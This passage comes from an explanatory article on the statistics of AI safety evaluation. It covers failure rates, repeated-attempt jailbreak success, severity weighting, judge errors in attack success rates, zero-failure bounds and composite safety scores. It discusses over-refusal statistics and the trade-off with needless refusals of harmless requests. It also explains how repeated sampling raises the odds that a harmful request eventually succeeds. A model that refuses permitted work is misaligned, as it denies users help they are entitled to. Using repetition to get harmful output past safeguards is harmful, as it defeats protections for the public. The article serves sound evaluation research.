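| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the reductions on the test and in real traffic are close. For psychosis and mania, 11% of the failures remained on the test and 35% in real traffic, about three times the share. OpenAI gave no starting rates for real traffic, so readers can't work out how many bad responses the update prevented.

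To get closer to that number, Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate on a test by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. Such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying gives about 1.1 and 6.9 failures per 100,000 queries, a sixfold difference, although the failure rates on the test differ only about twofold. The calculation assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on test requests, which is doubtful when designers choose test requests for their difficulty.

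The definition of failure also matters when an analyst scales up a small failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the rate by the expected number of queries and repeats the calculation under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful responses, the next adds any response that isn't a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. Few people would call gibberish a safety failure, though it is a nuisance for the user.

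### Repeated attempts

Suppose model A always helps with the same 1% of harmful requests and never with the others. Model B has an independent 0.5% chance of helping on each attempt at any harmful request. The table shows the share of requests that each model helps with at least once.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Model B | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

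For B, the share after *k* attempts is 1 − 0.995<sup>*k*</sup>. B's share is half of A's after one attempt and 39 times A's after 100. The single-attempt rate suits harms that add up, such as insults, because it describes what happens when many people each ask once. For dangerous instructions, the rate after 100 attempts is the better measure, because one persistent person can keep asking and needs to obtain them only once.

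Real models usually fall between these extremes. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the share after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> over all requests, so it depends on how *p* varies between requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this variation with a beta distribution. A beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 19.9 has a mean of 0.5%, the same as for model B, but most requests have almost no chance of success and a few have a much higher one. After 100 attempts, the share is about 17%, compared with 39% for model B.

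Under this model, the share of requests that have never succeeded after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−0.1</sup>, where 0.1 is the first parameter of the distribution. This decline is so slow that about two thirds of the requests would still not have succeeded after 1,000 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses similar power laws in published results, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts.

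An analyst can't convert between single-attempt and 100-attempt rates without knowing how success varies between requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models that rarely complied on a single attempt had substantially higher rates when the same requests were repeated 100 times. It cautions that the higher rate doesn't estimate the chance that any one response is harmful.

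Repetition also multiplies grading errors. Suppose a model never misbehaves, but the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response, independently of the others. After 100 attempts at each request, about 63% of requests would appear to have succeeded at least once.

### Severity grades

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 harmful requests, and a grader rates the severity of each response from 1 to 5, or 0 if it is harmless. The first model gives ten responses of severity 2, and the second gives one of severity 5. All their other responses score 0.

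| Value of grades 1 to 5 | First model's total | Second model's total | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 1 | Second |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 20 | 5 | Second |
| 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | First |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | First |

The second and third rows both keep the order of the grades, which is all that an ordinal scale establishes. The verdict depends on whether a response of severity 5 does more than ten times the harm of one of severity 2. If harm grows by a constant factor with each grade, the verdict changes when that factor passes the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. A pass/fail count is also a choice of scale, because it gives every failure the same value. Using ranks is one too, and it can hide a rare disaster.

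One way to set the values is to ask people who understand the harm. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues had experts assign values to four clinical grades of severity, numbered 0 to 3. The experts chose 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case of the highest grade counts as much as ten of the lowest harmful grade, instead of three as it would with equal steps.

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense only if the numbers stand for actual probabilities and amounts of harm. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates advice on separate 1 to 7 scales for likelihood and severity. On the likelihood scale, 2 means unlikely and 7 means virtually certain. An analyst who multiplied the two grades would give 14 both to an unlikely harm of the highest severity and to a virtually certain harm of severity 2. But if "unlikely" means 5% and "virtually certain" means 99%, the second harm is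 about 20 times as likely as the first, while its likelihood grade is only 3.5 times as high.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) combines the likelihood and severity of harm in a single scale, from negligible to high. A response can be rated high because the worst outcome would be severe or because a moderate harm is very likely. The paper uses the scale to compare how bad models' failures are as well as how often they occur. An analyst can't separate likelihood from severity afterwards, and multiplying the rating by a likelihood would count likelihood twice.

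Money gives severity a ratio scale, at least for harms that end in court. Yu and colleagues made a rough estimate of what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. They multiplied a 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark by:

- the share of queries that might exploit it, about 1%
- the share of infringements that lead to legal action, about 0.2%
- 3.6 million queries a year
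- damages of about $31,600 per case

The answer is around $10,000, but it is about 90 times higher if damages are near the top of the plausible range, at $2.9 million per case. Uncertainty about severity is therefore far larger than most differences between models' failure rates.

Totals of this kind also depend on how many people use a model, not just on how safe it is. In the teenage mental-health benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%, in scenarios involving suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimated a potential burden of harm about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%. That total would be useful to a public health agency but not to a parent choosing between the two models.

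Graders can also use the same scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, note that some people use only the ends of a scale, while others cluster their ratings around a few values. They check whether a person's higher grades go with a higher chance of a real violation, and whether that person grades violations above acceptable responses. They take the reference for a violation from either trained raters or the rest of the crowd. Passing both checks shows that someone orders harms sensibly, but not that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

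Some evaluators give the worst outcomes more weight instead of averaging all outcomes equally. *SHARP* (2026) divides severity grades by their maximum to put them between 0 and 1, then summarises them with statistics that emphasise the worst cases, so that many mild responses don't hide a severe one. But the division doesn't change the relative spacing of the grades, so the evaluator still has to justify that spacing.

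### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to draw harmful behaviour from a model that succeed, although researchers often calculate it per request instead. Researchers use it to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack works better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates often fail to support such claims. They set two conditions:

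- Conceptual coherence: the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
- Measurement validity: the rates measure those quantities accurately.

To state what they are measuring, researchers must define what counts as success, which population of harmful requests they mean, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing results without these definitions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A significance test would not make that comparison valid.

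A published comparison of two attack methods on the same model reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers generated 392 responses per request for the first method and submitted the most promising one to the judge, but generated only one per request for the second. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

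In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under 49 settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness. More randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it gave others that had practically no chance of success a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

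The second condition fails when the judge makes different errors on different models. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally unsafe systems. (The two error rates below follow from their totals.)

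| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful responses flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, yet the systems appear to differ by 14 points. An analyst who knows the judge's error rates on each system can subtract FPR from the measured rate and divide by TPR − FPR, which gives a corrected rate of 50% for both. Estimating those error rates requires human labels for each system.

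When harm is rare, a judge can distort the ratio between two models' harm rates even if its error rates are the same on both. Suppose the true rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. The measured rates are then about 1.1% and 1.4%, so the ratio falls from 5 to about 1.3.

The requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published study. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the requests, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

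### What judges change before the statistics begin

HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, comes with a standard judge so that researchers can compare their results. Using the same judge removes one source of variation, but the systems in the last table shared a judge and still got misleading scores. The choice of judge also comes before the rest of the analysis, because the judge produces the passes and failures that the analyst averages or tests.

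Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the wording of the judge's prompt alone can change the measured rate of harmful responses. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to every HarmBench request and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 grade them under 12 differently worded prompts, all containing the same definition of harm. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points, while the rate for GPT-4.1 varied by only 2.1 points.

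The swing was 39.6 points for copyright requests, zero for harassment and at most 5.4 for every other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they probably account for most of the overall swing. A developer who looked only at the overall swing would overestimate how much the wording matters for weapons or cybercrime.

The order of the models varied less between prompts than their rates did. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It averaged 0.89 across the 12 prompts (95% interval: 0.80 to 0.96), so two prompts typically disagreed about at most one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and MiniMax M2 was always the safest or tied for safest. Between them, Claude Sonnet 4-6 looked safer than GLM-5 under one prompt (5.8%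 against 7.9%) and less safe under another (16.8% against 15.0%). Without human labels, Zhang couldn't determine which prompt was right.

Different judges can differ even more in what they count as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. It then applied eight automated judges from this literature to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. For a judge that graded from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as success, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

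Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench judge gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator's labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. The moderation tool had flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them appeared to be refusals, mostly ones that mentioned bombs or weapons. Flagging refusals is an error, but other disagreements were about the definition of harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story is harmful if nobody would believe it. The annotator was one of the researchers, so the human labels are a reference point rather than the ground truth.

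But all eight judges in the experiment found that one of the two attacks succeeded far more often than the other, by 58 to 91 points depending on the judge and the model. This limits Chouldechova and colleagues' argument. When judges are imperfect but not wildly wrong, a very large difference can still show which attack works better, but not by how much. A difference of a few points can show this only if the full set of conditions is met.

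Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, accepts the criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur argues that the success rate is the wrong measure of how informative an attack is. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failure is then nine times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If another attack also works on 90% of unsafe models but on 85% of acceptable ones, a failure is only 1.5 times as probable for an acceptable model. Kaur acknowledges that it is difficult to estimate how often an attack succeeds against a model that is in fact acceptable.

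### When a test finds no failures

When a model fails none of *n* independent trials, the exact binomial method gives an upper bound on its failure rate *p*. Evaluators usually want only the upper bound here, so they set the probability of a clean result at 5% instead of the 2.5% used for a two-sided interval. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3.

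| Trials without a failure | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 54 | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

The first two rows come from *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), and the others come from Kaur. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* treats a safety result as an upper bound rather than a count of zero.

If one model has no failures in 20 trials and another has none in 2,100, the second has a smaller upper bound on its failure rate only because it was tested more. The evaluator knows more about the second model but has no evidence that it fails less often.

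A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is weaker evidence when the failure rates being compared are small. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as probable if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, which could make such small rates easier to study.

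The trials must also be independent. Benchmark designers often write families of prompts that are variations on one idea. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within it have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. A human tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial.

Evaluators may worry more about kinds of failure nobody has seen yet than about the overall failure rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. Evaluators can update the bound as results arrive and stop testing once it falls below a chosen threshold. The simplest form of the method assumes that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution.

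None of these bounds applies to deployment unless the evaluator can justify an assumption about how test requests relate to real ones. A model could fail on a type of request that is almost absent from the test but common in use. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

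Single-attempt results can also understate the risk from users who keep trying. Zero failures in 520 single attempts is compatible with a failure rate of 0.57% per attempt. If every request had that failure rate, as in model B, someone who tried the same request 100 times would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once.

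## Combining safety measures into one score

People choosing between models, such as regulators or corporate buyers, often want a single safety score. The tests behind it usually cover several hazards, and some also count the harmless requests that a model refuses. Whoever calculates the score has to decide how much a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another.

### Averages, minimums and thresholds

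Here are invented scores for two models, as the percentage of responses that were safe.

| | Self-harm | Fraud | Privacy | Weapons | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99 | 99 | 98 | 60 | 89 | 60 |
| Model B | 88 | 86 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 |

Model A ranks as safer on the mean because its good results on the other hazards outweigh its failures on weapons. A composite score that allows this kind of offsetting is called compensatory. The mean gives a percentage point the same weight on every hazard, so one fewer dangerous answer about fraud cancels out one more about weapons.

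Taking the minimum is non-compensatory, and so is setting a threshold for each hazard. If a model must give safe responses at least 85% of the time on every hazard, B passes and A fails, and improving on fraud wouldn't change A's result.

Real averages can hide weaknesses like A's. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) covers ten safety domains. The six highest-scoring models all averaged above 83%, but none gave safe responses most of the time in privacy and impersonation. With ten equally weighted domains, a model could average 90% while giving no safe responses in one of them.

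The geometric mean is a compromise that penalises a low score more than the arithmetic mean does. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) uses it to combine four measures for 12 models, after rescaling each measure so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0. A zero on any measure makes the composite zero, which happened to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 100, which means only that it was the best of the 12 on every measure. The rescaling also makes each score depend on the other models. For example, three models with attack success rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would get 100, 50 and 0. Adding a fourth model with a rate of 90% would change those scores to 100, 87.5 and 75. Two of the four measures also had a correlation of 0.996, so the composite counted one behaviour twice. The paper presents the composite only as a description of the models.

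Thresholds also have drawbacks. A model that scores 84% fails just as one that scores 20% does, and a model is more likely to fail by chance when there are many hazards. Suppose a model's true rate of safe responses is 97% on each of ten hazards, the threshold is 95%, and the evaluator sends 100 independent prompts per hazard. The model has an 8% chance of falling below the threshold on any one hazard, but a 57% chance of doing so on at least one of the ten. Chance also affects the minimum, because the lowest of ten noisy scores tends to be lower than the model's true lowest rate. Sending more prompts per hazard reduces both the chance failures and the error in the minimum.

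### Harmful requests and harmless ones

A model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request, so many evaluators also test whether models answer harmless requests that look suspicious. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 90% and answers 96%. If the composite score is the share of all prompts that a model handles correctly, which model scores higher depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test.

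| Harmless share of the prompts | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| 33.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 95.4% |

Existing benchmarks mix harmful and harmless prompts in very different proportions. According to Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), only 250 of the 2,250 prompts in WildJailbreak are harmless, while XSTest is evenly split. The cautious model would beat the other model with WildJailbreak's mix (96.0% to 90.7%) but lose to it with XSTest's.

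These percentages treat the two kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that one harmful answer is as bad as *w* needless refusals, and that a share *h* of requests are harmless. The expected cost per request is

0.02*w*(1 − *h*) + 0.20*h* for the cautious model, and
0.10*w*(1 − *h*) + 0.04*h* for the permissive one.

The cautious model is therefore better when *w* > 2*h*/(1 − *h*). If half of the requests are harmless, a harmful answer has to be more than twice as bad as a needless refusal. If 90% are harmless, it has to be more than 18 times as bad, and if 99.9% are harmless, it has to be about 2,000 times as bad. Most people would accept a ratio of 2,000 for instructions that could kill someone, but perhaps not for a rude joke.

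Changing the mix of prompts has the same effect as changing *w*, so a designer who reports the overall pass rate has chosen a weight, perhaps without meaning to.

### Item response theory and the three factors

A single safety score would be easier to defend if the different tests all measured the same underlying property. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, gives one way to check. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

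*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The model's ability is θ, and the item's difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination *a* controls how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. For an item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, models with abilities of −1 and 1 pass with probabilities of 27% and 73%. With *a* = 3, the probabilities are 5% and 95%.

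The analyst estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table of passes and failures. Two models that pass the same number of items can get different ability estimates, because passing an item with high discrimination counts for more. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), found that ability estimates could separate models whose raw safety scores were all close to the maximum. But discrimination measures how well an item separates models, not how much harm a failure would do, so these estimates also involve a choice about how to weight the items.

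*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers collected one response from each model to each item, scored it with the benchmark's prescribed judge, and dropped items on which every model got the same result.

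They then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables that would explain the correlations between the benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three 77%. These are the three factors, with the researchers' names for them.

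| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests) in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health questions) |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate correlation with contextual harm (0.65).

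The third factor is the least certain. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC have judges that look for particular strings of text, so the factor may partly reflect the method of scoring. The number of factors also depended on the statistical criterion. Two criteria selected three factors, while another version of one of them selected two. When the researchers fitted a statistical model with several abilities directly to the individual items, one common criterion (BIC) selected two abilities, but predictions for AI models left out of the fit kept improving up to four, by less each time. Every approach supported more than one factor, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

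An unweighted average of such benchmarks counts the same behaviour several times. Five of the eight mainly reward refusing harmful requests, and only one, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards answering harmless ones. A model that refused every request would average 83% across those six.

The average also mixes measures that reward refusals with measures that penalize them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to reproduce the resulting model ranking from only 25 items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96.

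The reversed composite is easier to estimate, but it measures strictness, while most people take safety to mean refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers call an average of opposed measures incoherent, which seems too strong. A household's total spending is a meaningful quantity even if rent and food spending are unrelated, because both are measured in money. The formula for the cautious and permissive models is coherent in the same way, if someone can justify *w*.

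Item response models can also be unreliable when there are many items but few AI models, as is typical in AI evaluation. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings when the set of AI models is small or their abilities aren't normally distributed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a related problem when they fitted an item response model to AdvBench results from half of their AI models and checked the 25 most discriminating items on the other half. The items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, or 68% when the researchers added prior assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values.

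### Different abilities inside one benchmark

A single benchmark can also mix several properties. BenchMIRT, a method from the research institute Ai2, gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the probability of passing is

σ(*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + *d*),

where *d* is higher for easier items. Ai2 fitted the method to results from 100 open-weight models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The table shows how strongly some of the safety benchmarks correlated with each. (The direction of a fitted ability is arbitrary, so the last column gives only the size of the correlation.)

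| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Size of correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

WildJailbreak's overall score appears to measure safety. Its harmless prompts were more closely associated with reasoning, but there are too few of them to affect the score much. XSTest has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and its score reflects both safety and reasoning.

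A composite score that includes BBQ will tend to rise as models get better at reasoning, and one that includes WMDP will tend to fall. A model gets a safer score on WMDP if it doesn't know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so weak models do well. WMDP is a sensible measure of what a model could teach a criminal, but a poor measure of how the model behaves.

Ai2 found one safety ability, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two or three factors. The results are compatible because the number of abilities found depends on which benchmarks the analyst includes. Six of Ai2's 16 benchmarks tested reasoning, so the largest division was between reasoning and everything else. Ai2 lists this as a limitation, along with the age of the models, which all came out by March 2025. BenchMIRT predicted individual answers more accurately than a model's average score on the benchmark did (79% versus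 70%), but the average was slightly better at predicting how models would rank on new questions.

### Whether an overall ranking carries over to other tests

Even if safety has several parts, some models might be better than others on most of them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks in four setups, one with direct questions and three with scaffolds. Gringras concluded that any composite safety index would have zero reliability.

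The conclusion rests on the generalizability coefficient,

*G* = σ<sub>m</sub>²/(σ<sub>m</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>²).

Here σ<sub>m</sub>² is the variance between the models' true overall scores, and σ<sub>e</sub>² is the variance in their measured averages that comes from the particular tests used. If *G* is 1, another set of similar tests would put the models in the same order. If it is 0, the order on one set does not help predict the order on the next. Suppose σ<sub>m</sub>² is 4 and disagreement between benchmarks makes σ<sub>e</sub>² 16 for a single benchmark. *G* is then 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. Averaging over four benchmarks divides σ<sub>e</sub>² by four, which raises *G* to 0.5, and averaging over 12 raises it to 0.75.

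In Gringras's data, the models ranked very differently on different benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came second on social bias and last on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The spread between the models' averages was no larger than this disagreement between benchmarks would produce on its own, so the estimate of σ<sub>m</sub>² was slightly negative (−0.00034). A variance can't be negative, so Gringras set it to zero, which makes *G* exactly 0.000.

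The 95% interval for *G* runs from 0.000 to 0.752. It comes from resampling only six models, so each resample can leave out several and repeat others. Gringras describes the upper end as good reliability. The data are therefore consistent both with no overall safety ranking and with one that four benchmarks measure fairly well. Gringras says this in the summary, but elsewhere claims that no consistent overall dimension exists, which the interval doesn't support. Nor does it support the projection that *G* would stay at zero even with 12 benchmarks. An estimate of zero stays at zero however many benchmarks are added, so the projection only repeats the original estimate. If *G* were really 0.752 with four benchmarks, and disagreement between benchmarks were the only source of error, it would be about 0.90 with 12.

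The conclusion here also depends on the estimand. Gringras describes the benchmarks as fixed, but the coefficient counts disagreement between them as error, which makes sense only if they represent a wider set of safety tests. On these four benchmarks alone, Claude Opus 4.6 gave safe responses 80.4% of the time, and the other five models between 66.6% and 69.7%. With over 10,000 responses per model, that lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the clear winner on this mix of tests, but not necessarily on others.

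Tests of AI agents, which use tools and take actions, give somewhat stronger evidence against a common ranking. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk: carrying out harmful tasks, obeying malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages, and breaking rules to reach a goal. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), where 1 means all the rankings are identical and 0 means every model has the same average rank.

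Four random rankings would give a *W* of 0.25 on average, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance. The average correlation between two of the rankings was about −0.2. A large *p*-value doesn't prove that there is no agreement, but an average correlation of only about 0.26 would have been significant at the 5% level, so strong agreement between these four benchmarks is unlikely. With rankings this different, the weights largely determine which model comes first in a composite.

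### When a ranking survives different weights

The weights matter less when the components rank the models in much the same order, or when the formula lets one low score dominate. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, compared methods for preventing image models from producing harmful pictures. SPQR combines four scores:

- Safety: 1 minus the harmfulness score as a fraction of its maximum.
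- Prompt adherence: how well pictures match harmless prompts, relative to a strong reference model.
- Quality: how realistic the pictures look, rescaled between the worst and best of the methods compared.
- Robustness: 1/(1 + e<sup>Δ</sup>), where Δ is how much harmfulness rises after someone trains the model further on harmless pictures.

The composite is the harmonic mean of the four scores, which is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Users can multiply each reciprocal by a weight, but Alam and colleagues set all the weights to 1. They consider the ranking of the methods more informative than the size of the scores.

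The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lowest score, so a ranking based on it can stay the same when the weights change. Suppose one method scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 on four measures, and another scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.10. The second has the higher harmonic mean, 0.27 to 0.17, although it is worse on three of the four measures. If the weight on the first measure doubles, the second method still ranks higher, by 0.30 to 0.21.

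Robustness could easily be that lowest score. If Δ is in percentage points, as the safety formula suggests, a rise of 5 points gives a robustness of 0.007. If Δ is a fraction, the same rise gives 0.49. To test how stable such a ranking is, an analyst should therefore try different units for Δ and at least one other kind of average, as well as different weights.

*StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, shows how to check whether the weights in a composite score matter. Its score combines business results, reliability and continuity. The ranking of seven models stayed nearly the same under three sets of weights, but all three sets gave business results at least half the weight, so the comparison was too narrow to show much.

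The published averages use three sets of weights, which is enough to work out the three component scores and test the ranking more widely. Continuity is close to its maximum for every model. Ranking the models on reliability alone gives the same order as ranking them on business results alone, except that GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking is therefore stable because the components agree.

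An analyst can check whether a composite's ranking depends on its weights by ranking the models on each component alone. A model that is ahead on every component is ahead under all positive weights. If two models change places between components, each scores higher under some weights, and the analyst can calculate the weights at which their order changes. Li and colleagues' results suggest that rankings on agent safety benchmarks would often depend on the weights.

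### Alternatives to a single score

The simplest alternative is to report the measures separately. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) does this even for single responses, with separate judgements of whether the model completed the task, followed the policy, created a risk or refused. In a small pilot with 54 responses, 46 followed the policy but only 36 fully completed the task, so at least ten followed the policy without fully completing the task. A single pass/fail label would have hidden that difference. Reynolds also says that the results don't support a universal safety score. However, separate scores leave readers to decide how much weight to give each one, and a reader with 20 scores and no guidance may just average them.

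Thresholds suit severe hazards, where no amount of good behaviour elsewhere would make a failure acceptable. They don't rank the models that pass, but an evaluator can compare those models on usefulness or cost. Someone still has to justify each threshold, and the evaluator needs enough prompts to tell which side of it a model is on.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NIST, proposes measurement trees. The data are the leaves, and each node above them summarises the nodes below it with a function that the designer chooses. For example, a tree could average the results within each hazard and then take the minimum across hazards. Both the grouping and the functions affect the final score. Suppose the data are 1, 3, 2 and 2. Grouping them in pairs and taking means throughout gives 2, while taking maximums gives 3. Putting the 1 in its own group and the other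 three values in another, then taking means, gives 1.67.

The trees let readers see these choices and trace a poor overall score to the hazard behind it. Greenberg and colleagues rank one tree above another only if the first is at least as good at every node, which leaves many pairs of models unranked. Until someone develops better ways to show the uncertainty, they consider the trees better suited to describing models than to comparing them.

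If a decision needs a single number, the person responsible for the decision should set the weights, preferably before seeing the results. A children's tutoring service and a hospital that needs frank answers about drug overdoses could reasonably choose different weights. A benchmark designer can't know the right weights for both, but can publish the component scores and the weight at which the winner changes. If 90% of the hospital's requests are harmless, for example, it would only need to decide whether one harmful answer is worse than 18 needless refusals. If it is, the cautious model is better than the permissive one.

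## Reporting the spread of results across methods

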